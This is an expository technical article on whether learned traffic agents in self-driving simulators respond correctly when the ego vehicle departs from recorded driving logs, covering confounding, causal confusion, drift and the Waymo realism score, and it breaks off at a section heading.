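# Testing whether traffic agents learned from driving logs respond correctly when the ego vehicle departs from the log

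## What learned traffic agents are and what a simulator asks of them

Developers of self-driving cars do much of their testing in simulation because trials on public roads are expensive and put people at risk. A traffic simulator places the car under test, the *ego vehicle*, on a digital map and moves it as the driving software directs. Every other car, cyclist or pedestrian in the scene is a *surrounding agent*, and the simulator must determine how each one moves. Older methods replay a recording or apply hand-written rules. Increasingly, developers use a neural network trained to imitate recorded traffic.

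Such a network can produce traffic that looks very much like the recording. A developer also needs the agents to respond roughly as real road users would when the ego vehicle does something the recorded car did not, but cannot check this directly from the recording alone.

### Driving logs

A *driving log* is a recording of real traffic, usually made by a sensor-equipped car on public roads. Researchers who study behaviour mostly work with what perception software has extracted from the raw camera and laser data: a box for each road user with a position, heading, size and speed, plus a map and the state of the traffic lights. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition for simulated road users based on one large collection of these logs, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scene in the dataset has about one second of history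 and eight seconds of future, at ten frames a second. A simulator uses the history to place every road user, then hands control to the model that moves the agents.

How people drove during the recording matters too. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The team's drivers steered by hand and were told to drive naturally and safely. The team left out night and heavy rain. They also inferred the state of the traffic lights from the traffic, reasoning that if vehicles were crossing a junction in some direction, the light for that direction was presumably green. So a log is partly a reconstruction, and it records how vehicles moved but not why. It also contains no cases where a driver cut in front of another just to see how they would react.

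### One merge, two simple agents

Suppose a log shows the ego vehicle in a merging lane as another car approaches in the main lane at 80 km/h. The recorded driver waits for that car to pass and pulls in behind it. A developer now puts new driving software in charge of the ego vehicle, and the software merges at once, 10 m in front of the other car and at the same speed. The other car must now respond to the merge, but in the log it drove on at 80 km/h past a waiting driver.

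*Log replay* makes every surrounding agent repeat its recorded path, whatever the ego vehicle does. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that nothing could be closer to real behaviour if the ego vehicle also repeats its recorded path. Replay can become unrealistic when the ego vehicle departs from that path. In the merge, the replayed car stays at 80 km/h, 0.45 seconds behind the ego vehicle. Had the software merged at 70 km/h instead, the gap would have shrunk by 2.8 metres every second, and the replayed car would have hit the ego vehicle after 3.6 seconds. A developer can't fairly blame the software for that crash without knowing whether a real driver would have braked. Montali and colleagues conclude that replayed agents are far more aggressive than real drivers.

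The usual rule-based alternative is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, designed for studying traffic jams. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

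Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $T$ the desired time gap, $s_0$ the distance kept in a standing queue, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate. The first two terms in the bracket speed the car up towards $v_0$. The last term slows it, and grows quickly once the actual gap falls below the desired gap $s^*$.

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, simulated almost exactly this merge, with both cars at 80 km/h and 10 m between them. With their settings for a car ($v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1.4 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s²), the desired gap is about 35 m, the squared ratio of desired to actual gap is about 12.5, and the formula gives a deceleration of roughly 16 m/s². That is twice the 8 m/s² they take as the physical limit, so their simulated car brakes at that limit.

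They regard this as an overreaction. The two cars are going at the same speed, and people generally trust the driver in front not to make an emergency stop for no reason, which is why so many follow at less than a second without crashing. In the same merge, their modified model never brakes harder than 2 m/s² and slows to about 69 km/h, compared with 68 km/h for plain IDM. This shows that a much gentler response was possible, although the modified model isn't a measurement of human drivers either.

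IDM has the opposite fault before the merge. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle directly ahead, so it does nothing while the ego vehicle edges towards its lane. It can't move over to make room either. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane, and in *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) they keep to the path in the log and change only their speed along it. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the same driving software for eight seconds at a time among different kinds of agents. The rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.33% with IDM, 1.53% with log replay and 1.45% with their own learned agents. They attribute the IDM figure to late reactions, but Montali and colleagues call IDM agents "overly accommodating". Both may be right, since in the merge the car behind ignores the ego vehicle until it is in the lane and then gives way far more than it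 needs to.

When a test is described as having reactive traffic, it also helps to check which agents react. nuPlan's rule-based option controls only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

### Agents that learn from the log

*Imitation learning* replaces the rule with a model fitted to recorded behaviour. The simplest version is *behaviour cloning*, which treats driving as ordinary supervised learning. Developers cut the log into $N$ pairs, each consisting of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the recorded driver took in it, and adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

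$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),a_i\big)$$

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The function $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. It is typically squared error for continuous quantities such as steering, and cross-entropy when the policy picks from a fixed set of movements.

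In the running example, the log pairs the ego car waiting in the merging lane with the main-lane car holding its speed. The loss is small if the policy also holds its speed in that situation. This episode doesn't show how to respond to a car 10 m ahead, so the policy's behaviour in the tested merge has to come from other scenes in which a car did pull out.

Current models are considerably more elaborate than this. Some divide motion into a vocabulary of short movements and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Others start from random noise and refine it step by step into paths for all the agents at once. As in behaviour cloning, their basic training uses the log as the standard of correctness.

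Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness called *covariate shift*. The policy is trained on situations that human drivers brought about, but in simulation its own earlier actions help create the situations it faces, so small errors can carry it steadily further from anything in the log.

*Adversarial imitation* is one way to address this. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify whether a situation-action pair came from the simulation or the log, while the driving policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator misclassifies. The policy generates these pairs by driving its own rollouts, so it also trains on the situations its mistakes lead to. Rahmani and colleagues cite work on highway traffic in which this gave more realistic car-following than behaviour cloning, especially over longer rollouts. Because the reference is still logged traffic, the discriminator can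 detect a reaction that looks unlike the log, but it has no examples of the right reaction to a manoeuvre that no logged driver made.

### Open loop and closed loop

A trained model can run in two ways. In *open loop*, it predicts the whole future at once from the opening second or so. In *closed loop*, it produces a short piece of motion, the simulator moves everybody, and the model observes the new scene before it goes on. Montali and colleagues require the closed-loop version in their competition, with a fresh observation ten times a second, and they require entrants to keep the ego vehicle separate from the rest:

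$$q^{\text{world}}(o_t\mid o_{<t})=\pi\big(o_t^{\text{ego}}\mid o_{<t}\big)\;q\big(o_t^{\text{env}}\mid o_{<t}\big)$$

The next state of the scene, $o_t$, has two parts. The ego vehicle's part comes from its policy $\pi$, and the surrounding agents' part comes from the traffic model $q$. Each part depends only on what has happened so far and on the map and traffic signals, which the formula omits. In principle, a developer can then replace $\pi$ with any driving software without changing $q$.

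An open-loop prediction made before the merge cannot account for the merge. If the model predicts that the car behind will continue at 80 km/h, that car will do so whatever the ego vehicle does. A closed-loop model receives the ego vehicle's new position as an input, but may not use it well. Its response may also be delayed, because a model may carry out several planned steps before it observes the scene again. With half a second between observations, a car at 80 km/h can travel 11 m before it begins to respond.

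Authors apply "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to different parts of the system. nuPlan has a mode in which the ego vehicle drives in closed loop while all other road users repeat the log, so "closed-loop" there does not imply that they react to it. Fu and colleagues call behaviour cloning "open-loop" imitation because of how the training works, but developers can and commonly do run the resulting policy in closed loop.

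### Three questions about the same merge

Suppose the car behind now slows to 72 km/h in the simulation. Whether that is correct depends on which question the simulation is meant to answer. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such questions, following Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let $H$ be the history up to the moment of decision and $Y$ what happens afterwards.

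- Observation: what usually follows when a car merges? This is $p(Y\mid H,\text{merge})$, and one could estimate it by collecting logged merges that began in similar situations and looking at what the cars behind did.
- Intervention: what follows if we make the ego vehicle merge? This is $p(Y\mid H,\mathrm{do}(\text{merge}))$, where "do" means that the experimenter sets the action from outside, whatever a driver in that seat would have chosen.
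- Single-episode counterfactual: what would have happened in this very episode had the ego car merged? This is $p(Y_{\text{merge}}\mid H,F^{+})$, where $F^{+}$ is the rest of the recording, in which the ego car waited.

The first two questions can have different answers because drivers choose when to act. A driver who pulls out has often noticed that the car behind is leaving room, so the cars behind in logged merges may be more willing to yield than the cars a tested vehicle might cut in on. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two answers are the same only when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond what the history already contains.

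The third question differs from the second in using evidence from the rest of the recording. Suppose the recording shows the car in the main lane speeding up a moment later. This is evidence about its driver, and a proper counterfactual would first infer from the whole recording what this driver was like, then change the ego car's action, and then work out what follows. An accident investigator may well need that, but a developer testing driving software usually doesn't, since the software has to handle the whole range of drivers who might be in the car behind. A simulator that starts its agents from the history and ignores the rest of the recording isn't meant to answer the third question.

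Researchers in this field often say "counterfactual" without specifying which question they mean. Rahmani and colleagues use *counterfactual validity* mostly for the second question. Simulated agents have it if they respond to an intervention on the ego vehicle as real road users would. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish it from statistical fidelity, the match between simulated and real traffic that realism scores measure, and they note that the two goals may require different models and tests.

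Their main worry is that passive logs "do not uniquely identify" how surrounding agents would react once the ego vehicle departs from the log. A simulator may then produce very realistic traffic while the ego vehicle follows the log but implausible reactions once it doesn't, with agents that fail to brake or that yield when they shouldn't. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, trace this problem to the fact that a log contains outcomes only for the actions somebody took. Partial remedies include adding artificial disturbances to the training data and letting agents learn by driving against copies of themselves, but Rahmani and colleagues find that none comes with a principled guarantee.

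If the simulated car behind always makes room, the developer's software will look safe even when it forces its way into gaps. If the car never makes room, even a reasonable merge will look reckless. Two models could fit the recording of the waiting driver equally well and still differ in whether the car makes room.

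## Why matching the log does not settle the response

When two models fit the log equally well but respond differently to the ego vehicle, recording more traffic of the same kind may not show which is right. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Imitation learning fits the frequencies in the log. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model converges on $P(\text{response}\mid\text{ego action})$, which is how often road users responded in a certain way after the ego driver chose a certain action.
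2. A developer testing new software needs $P(\text{response}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{ego action}))$, because the software now sets the action.
3. These two probabilities agree if the log records every common cause of the ego action and the response, and if ego drivers in the log took that action in comparable situations.
4. Nobody can tell from a log alone whether it records every common cause, and the manoeuvres that developers most want to test are often rare in it.

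The first three premises are close to pure mathematics. The real disagreement is about the fourth, and about how large the resulting error is.

To see where the two probabilities come apart, let $A$ be the ego action, $R$ the response and $H$ the history that the model sees. Let $U$ be a *hidden common cause*, meaning something missing from the log that influenced both the ego driver and the other road user. Then

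$$P(R\mid H,A)=\sum_u P(R\mid H,A,u)\,P(u\mid H,A)$$

$$P(R\mid H,\mathrm{do}(A))=\sum_u P(R\mid H,A,u)\,P(u\mid H)$$

Both lines average the same responses but with different weights. In the first line, the ego driver's choice gives information about $U$, because $U$ influenced that choice. The do-operator removes this influence, so the action carries no information about $U$ and the weights in the second line depend only on the history.

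### Watching a cut-in and forcing one

Here is an invented example. Half of all following drivers are courteous and half are assertive. Ego drivers pick up a cue, perhaps a nod or a flash of the headlights, and cut in on 90% of the courteous followers but only 10% of the assertive ones. The log omits the cue. Courteous followers brake for a cut-in 95% of the time and assertive ones 20% of the time, and nobody brakes if the ego driver stays put. In 2,000 encounters this gives:

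| | Courteous | Assertive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cut-ins in the log | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Follower brakes | 855 | 20 | 875 (87.5%) |
| Cut-ins if the developer forces every one | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Follower brakes | 950 | 200 | 1,150 (57.5%) |

A traffic agent that imitates the log perfectly brakes after 87.5% of cut-ins, so no comparison with the log will reveal an error. But if driving software merges without first looking for the follower's nod, real followers would brake only 57.5% of the time. Followers fail to brake after 12.5% of cut-ins in the simulator and 42.5% on the road, so the developer underestimates how often this happens by a factor of 3.4.

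The gap of 30 percentage points arises because courteous followers are 75 points more likely to brake and make up 90% of the followers in logged cut-ins rather than 50% (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30). The gap would disappear if all followers responded alike, or if ego drivers couldn't tell courteous followers from the others.

The braking rate in the log would also change with different ego drivers. If they read the cue less well, and cut in on 70% of courteous and 30% of assertive followers, the same followers would brake after 72.5% of logged cut-ins. A model of the followers therefore partly reflects how well the recorded ego drivers read the cue.

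*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a model that fits its training data but mispredicts what happens when the agent acts differently. An agent that walks into a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy is worth 1 and hugging the grizzly is worth −0.5, so hugging without looking is worth 0.25 on average. If the training data come from an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model that sees only actions and rewards will predict nearly 1 for a hug. An agent that plans with this model will enter the forest even if it could stay at home for a sure 0.6. The paper's general rule is that any information the acting policy used but the model lacks is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the actions and their outcomes.

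A model can also make the opposite error and exaggerate how strongly drivers react when the ego vehicle brakes. If the ego car and the car behind it often brake together for hazards that the log doesn't contain, the model may attribute the follower's braking to the ego car's. It would then predict too strong a reaction when the ego car brakes without such a hazard. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for driving models, has a special label for two vehicles that brake at the same moment for a hazard outside the camera frame.

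### Two worlds with the same log

Now suppose there is only one type of follower, who brakes for any cut-in with probability 87.5%, and that ego drivers cut in at random in half of encounters. The log again has 2,000 encounters, 1,000 cut-ins and 875 cases of braking. Here, forcing the cut-in makes followers brake 87.5% of the time, so the imitator's response is correct.

As long as each follower appears only once, collecting more logs cannot distinguish these two worlds, because everything the log records occurs with the same frequency in both. Distinguishing them requires outside knowledge or an experiment.

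The log does put limits on the answer. In 1,000 of the encounters the ego driver never cut in, so nobody knows whether those followers would have braked. If all of them would have, the braking rate under a forced cut-in is 93.75%. If none would have, it is 43.75%. This range is wide even though half of all encounters contain a cut-in. If only one encounter in a hundred did, and the followers again braked after 87.5% of cut-ins, the range would run from 0.9% to 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on driving world models, point to older work on limits like these.

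*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses pairs of worlds like this to prove when imitation cannot work. In its driving example, drone footage of highway traffic gives the speeds and positions of a car and the car in front, but omits the front car's tail light, which the human driver also watched. In a toy version where every variable is 0 or 1, the human scored 1, but a policy that takes each action exactly as often as the human did scores 0.5 on average, because its actions are unrelated to the light.

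### When watching is enough

If the log did record the follower's type, or another variable $Z$ that accounts for the link between the hidden cause and the ego action, one could recover the effect of the intervention by *back-door adjustment*:

$$P(R\mid\mathrm{do}(A))=\sum_z P(R\mid A,z)\,P(z)$$

For the cut-in this gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%, the right answer, from logged data alone.

The same correction matters in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a medical comparison in which open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%. Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large stones (73% against 69%). Applying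 the formula with stone size as $Z$ reverses the overall figures, giving 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive treatment.

That worked because someone had recorded the size of the stones. Bottou and colleagues stress that the main problem is confounders nobody knows about, and that randomisation deals with those too, because a coin toss doesn't depend on anything about the patient. A driving log contains no such randomisation.

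The formula's second requirement is that $P(A\mid z)$ must be above zero for every $z$ that occurs. If ego drivers never cut in on assertive followers, the log has no information about how those followers respond to a cut-in, even if it records their type. In the example, the 20% figure comes from only 100 cases. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet, because each variable added to the log may remove a hidden cause but also splits the data into smaller groups, more of which will contain no cut-ins.

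The first condition can hold even if the log omits some influences on the follower, because only influences that also affect the ego action cause bias. For example, a follower's bad mood that no ego driver could detect makes the response more variable, but both probabilities average over it in the same way.

Even so, the formula is hard to apply to driving. *CausalVAD* (2026), which tries to apply it inside end-to-end driving software, identifies the main obstacle as a confounder that is both unrecorded and high-dimensional. It therefore uses a learned substitute for $Z$. This can help where the hidden cause leaves traces in the recorded data, but a nod that left no trace cannot be recovered.

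### Three other sources of wrong responses

Simulated agents can also respond wrongly because of a lack of support in the training data, causal confusion or drift. All three can look the same on screen, with the car behind reacting unreasonably when the ego vehicle cuts in.

*Support* is the range of situations and ego actions that the log contains often enough to learn from. Suppose a developer makes the ego vehicle cut in 3 m ahead of the follower, but the log has no cut-in closer than 8 m. Even if the log recorded every common cause, the network would have no example of such a close cut-in to fit. It will still extrapolate a movement from wider gaps. That movement may well be sensible, but two networks with the same training error can extrapolate differently, and the log can't be used to check which is right.

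*Causal confusion* arises when a model relies on the wrong input variable. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings very well by braking when the light is on, but it then fails to brake for pedestrians on the road. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

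They tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that some also received the expert's previous action as input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the game screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When put in control, those given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed altogether. In Pong, they scored worse despite having lower prediction error.

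For driving, de Haan and colleagues rely on earlier results from a photorealistic video game. Networks that saw the car's past path predicted held-out data better than networks that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but they drove little more than half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for collisions, so the direction of the difference is more convincing than its size.

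These experiments concern a vehicle's own driving policy, but traffic agents can have the same weakness. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as the usual cause. A car that was cruising a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still cruising now, so an agent can predict the log very well by repeating its previous action. Such an agent would hold 80 km/h when the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it, even though its input includes the ego vehicle's position. This failure would not reflect any driver's temperament.

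*Drift* comes from the model's own errors, through the covariate shift described earlier. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that brakes by mistake near a yellow light. The car has learned that braking usually follows braking, so it keeps braking and departs further from anything the human driver did.

The standard bounds show how bad this can get. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. If instead the developer can keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches, the growth is only $T\epsilon$. For an eight-second scene at ten steps a second with a 1% error rate, that is a worst case of 64 wrong steps out of 80, compared with fewer than one. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

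- In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert exactly. Enough data then brings $\epsilon$ to zero and drift disappears.
- In the hard regime, the model can't represent the expert exactly and will reach situations the expert never visited. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the expert.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the model is again imperfect, but the expert visited every situation it will reach at least occasionally. Plain cloning can still do badly here, but they show that existing recordings plus an accurate simulator are enough to get back to $T\epsilon$.

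An ego deviation can move a scene from the Goldilocks regime to the hard regime by putting the surrounding agents in situations that no logged driver faced. The remedy is also difficult to apply here because it requires an accurate simulator of other road users, which is what the developer is trying to build.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal reading of the earlier experiments. They argue that the networks could see the previous action, so it can't be a hidden confounder, and the trouble must come from limited data or a limited model. Plain cloning converges on the right policy when all variables are observed and the data are unlimited and have full support. They accept that an unobserved common cause would prevent this even with infinite data. Both sides agree that low error on recorded data is followed by poor behaviour in closed loop, which Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023)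 also describe in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

For someone running a test, the causes differ most usefully in whether more data would help and in whether the fault appears before the ego vehicle has deviated at all:

| Cause | Would unlimited logs of the same kind cure it? | Does it show while the ego vehicle keeps to its recorded path? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | No | Usually not |
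| Lack of support | Only if drivers sometimes perform the manoeuvre | No |
| Causal confusion | Yes, with enough variety and a flexible model | Often, once agents run in closed loop |
| Drift | Yes, if the model can match human drivers exactly | Yes, increasingly in longer rollouts |

### Taking an action as evidence

Step-by-step traffic models predict each movement from everything before it, including their own earlier output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how hidden common causes cause such models to make errors.

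Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In the recordings, every opened box contains the prize. When the model picks a box itself, it picks at random but treats the choice as the expert's, so it predicts the prize with certainty when the true probability is one half. They call this a self-delusion.

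In a longer example, a model imitates a gambler at a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the gambler picks the best one 60% of the time. Ortega and colleagues ran two versions of the model three times each, for twenty rounds per run. The first version took its own past choices as evidence of which arm the gambler favoured, so pulling an arm made it more likely to pull that arm again, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. The second version treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, and it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

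A traffic model that conditions on past actions responds incorrectly when separate software controls the ego vehicle. When the model moves every car, it generates a cut-in together with a follower who is probably courteous, so braking after 87.5% of cut-ins is right for that traffic. When a developer hands the ego vehicle to new software, the model receives its cut-in as if it were a logged one. The cut-in then makes the simulated driver more accommodating, because the model responds as if the chance of a courteous follower had risen from 50% to 90%, even though the new software had no information about the follower.

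According to Ortega and colleagues, more recordings don't fix this problem, however expressive the model is. Their correction requires an expert who can say what to do as the model acts, and in 2021 they considered making the correction from recordings alone an open problem. They say the problem disappears or becomes negligible if there is no hidden common cause or if observations reveal it. For example, if a few seconds of driving clearly show that the follower is assertive, the cut-in gives the model almost no new information.

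### Why a discriminator inherits the problem

Adversarial imitation can reduce drift, but the log is still the discriminator's standard. For each combination $x$ of situation, ego action and response, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{log}}(x)}{p_{\text{log}}(x)+p_{\text{sim}}(x)}$$

If the ego vehicle behaves as in the log and the follower brakes after 87.5% of cut-ins, the two distributions match. $D$ is then one half everywhere, so it provides no signal for changing the policy.

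Letting the ego vehicle deviate during training can make the simulated followers' responses worse. Suppose it cuts in at random in half of all encounters, and the followers already respond correctly, braking in 57.5% of cut-ins. A cut-in without braking then makes up 21.25% of simulated encounters but only 6.25% of logged ones, so the discriminator gives such a case a 23% chance of being real. Training therefore penalises followers for correctly not braking, and pushes the braking rate up towards 87.5%.

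Some researchers have changed the discriminator to allow for hidden causes. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one version whose training aims to block the back-door paths through which a hidden cause links an action to its outcome. Such methods need a recorded variable that blocks those paths, and the tail-light example has none. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) report that on long tasks with many variables, the earlier causal version of adversarial imitation is unstable and needs a lot of data, while the causal version of cloning has compounding errors. Their proposed replacements also depend on finding the right variables to adjust for.

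### The case for a step-by-step model

A defender of learned agents can accept the mathematics and reply that traffic isn't much like the invented example. A courteous follower usually eases off, which appears in the log as a falling speed and a growing gap. A model that sees the full state of the scene and reacts step by step already has that information when the ego vehicle moves. Given the state, the ego action adds no information about the follower, so the two probabilities are equal.

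In theory, copying works if the learner sees everything the expert acted on and nothing hidden affects both the expert's action and its outcome. Spencer and colleagues cite this result for plain cloning, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove a version of it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that passive data can sometimes answer a question such as whether braking hard will prevent an accident. No general rule forbids learning responses from logs.

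*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), a prediction model from Waymo, chooses each agent's next movement from 169 options, twice a second. All agents move at once, then observe one another and move again. To predict a reaction, Seff and colleagues fix one agent's actions and roll out the rest. Each movement depends only on earlier ones, so the fixed agent's later actions can't influence other agents' earlier ones, as they can in models that are given its whole future path.

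Predicting step by step removes some false correlations. If two cars in a line both slow down, a model that predicts their whole paths at once may not capture which one caused the other to brake, and predicting in time order helps distinguish cause from effect. But Seff and colleagues call the result an approximation of an intervention "in the absence of confounders", and add that the effects of interventions can't in general be determined from observational data. They list self-delusion among the model's theoretical limits.

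They also say that these limits don't prevent strong forecasting in practice, and the model did take first place in Waymo's interactive prediction challenge. That result is good evidence about forecasting but weak evidence about interventions. The challenge compares predictions with the log, where human drivers chose when to cut in, so a model with the wrong response to a forced cut-in would score just as well.

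### How far driving logs meet the conditions

The "full state" in a typical log leaves out gestures, eye contact and headlight flashes, which drivers use to negotiate over a gap. Recorded traffic light states can also be uncertain. In nuPlan, they are inferred from the traffic, so the record of a very important common cause of drivers' behaviour is partly a guess based on the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain.

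A longer history can make up for some of this. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden causes that the expert could see from those that nobody saw, and shows that a policy with access to past behaviour can infer something about the first kind. But a Waymo scene includes only about a second of history, which isn't much time to judge a driver's temperament. Extra history also has a drawback, because it makes it easier for an agent to copy its own last action.

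Driving logs contain few examples of the situations that matter most, such as tight cut-ins. Rahmani and colleagues list highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, as containing 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 lane changes. That is about one lane change for every twenty vehicles, and only some of those will have been tight cut-ins. They also find that existing datasets overwhelmingly show ordinary driving, mostly from a few American and European cities and Singapore. According to Ma and colleagues, dangerous events make up a smaller share of the data as scenes grow more complex. A larger log contains more of these events, but they remain spread across many more kinds of situation.

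Some datasets do better on one condition and worse on the other. exiD, recorded by the same drone method at seven German motorway ramps, covers 69,000 vehicles in 16 hours of recording and concentrates on merging and lane changes. It should give far better support for the merge than recordings of general city driving. But aerial recordings of this kind can leave out the tail lights that drivers respond to.

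A tester can measure support by counting logged cases with a similar gap, similar speeds and a similar ego action. Hidden common causes cannot be counted this way, and the best guide to them is what led the ego driver to act. People brake for a red light or a pedestrian largely regardless of who is behind them, so those logged cases are close to an experiment, provided the log also records the light or the pedestrian. If a learned agent ignores an ego vehicle that brakes at an ordinary distance, causal confusion or drift is therefore a more likely explanation than a hidden cause. Hidden causes are more likely in a merge, because the ego driver chooses the moment by watching the follower. Support is also weaker, because drivers in ordinary traffic rarely merge at 80 km/h into a gap of 10 m.

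## What realism scores measure and what they leave out

Researchers usually compare traffic models by a *realism score*, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles logged traffic. The best known comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A high score there is good evidence that agents move like the road users in the log, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to an ego vehicle that departs from the log, because the scoring never deliberately includes one.

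### From 32 rollouts to one number

For each of about 45,000 test scenes, entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of history. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for every road user present at the end of that history, up to 128 road users. They run the simulations on their own computers and upload only the resulting paths.

Ideally one would compare the simulated futures with many real futures of the same scene. But the log has only one future for each history, as Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the page with the current rules, points out. The scoring software therefore estimates how likely that one future was, judging by the 32 rollouts. Since no rollout would match the recording exactly, the software compares ten features of the paths:

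| Group | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 20% |
| Interaction | Collision (25%), distance to nearest object, time to collision | 45% |
| Map | Leaving the road (25%), distance to road edge, running a red light | 35% |

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* gives the weights for motion, collisions and leaving the road. The other two group weights can be calculated from the group scores and totals that entrants publish.

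For each agent $a$ and feature $d$, the software sorts the values from all 32 rollouts into bins. The share of values in a bin serves as its estimated probability $\hat p_{d,a}$. The software then looks up the bin $k_{d,a,t}$ that the recorded road user was in at each moment $t$, and takes the geometric mean over the set $V$ of all scored agents and moments:

$$m_d=\Big[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat p_{d,a}(k_{d,a,t})\Big]^{1/|V|},\qquad \text{score}=\sum_d w_d\,m_d$$

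Here $w_d$ is the weight of the feature, and the final score is the average over all scenes.

Take the speed of the main-lane car in the merge, and suppose it is the only scored agent. In the recording the ego vehicle waits, and the main-lane car spends six seconds in one speed bin and the last two in the bin below. The rollouts contain 32 × 80 = 2,560 speeds, of which 70% fall in the first bin, 20% in the second and 10% elsewhere. The recorded car was in the first bin for 60 of its 80 time steps and in the second for 20, so

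$$m_{\text{speed}}=0.7^{60/80}\times 0.2^{20/80}\approx 0.51$$

Rollouts that matched the recorded proportions of 75% and 25% exactly would have scored 0.57, which is why even a perfect copy of the log scores well below 1.

A speed that no rollout produced gets a count of 0.1, so its probability is small but not zero. One such time step out of 80 would still lower this car's speed score by more than a tenth. Varied rollouts therefore score higher than identical ones. When Montali and colleagues tested a prediction model called Wayformer, it scored 0.421 with varied rollouts and 0.338 with 32 copies of the most likely one.

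The calculation ignores timing. The simulated cars would get the same 0.51 if they slowed down in the first two seconds instead of the last two. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a model wouldn't have to brake at exactly the recorded moment. But a reaction has to come after its cause, and on speed alone, a car that brakes before a merge can score the same as one that brakes after it.

Collisions and road departures count once per rollout, however long or severe they are. If the recorded car had no collision and the simulated one collides in 4 of 32 rollouts, its collision score is about 0.87. Cornelisse started with recorded paths that scored 0.82. Adding one artificial collision to every rollout lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout hardly changed it.

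*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official evaluation covers a selected subset of agents rather than every moving one, favouring those with long enough recorded futures. The evaluation may therefore leave out the driver whose reaction matters most to a tester.

### Current rules and leading scores

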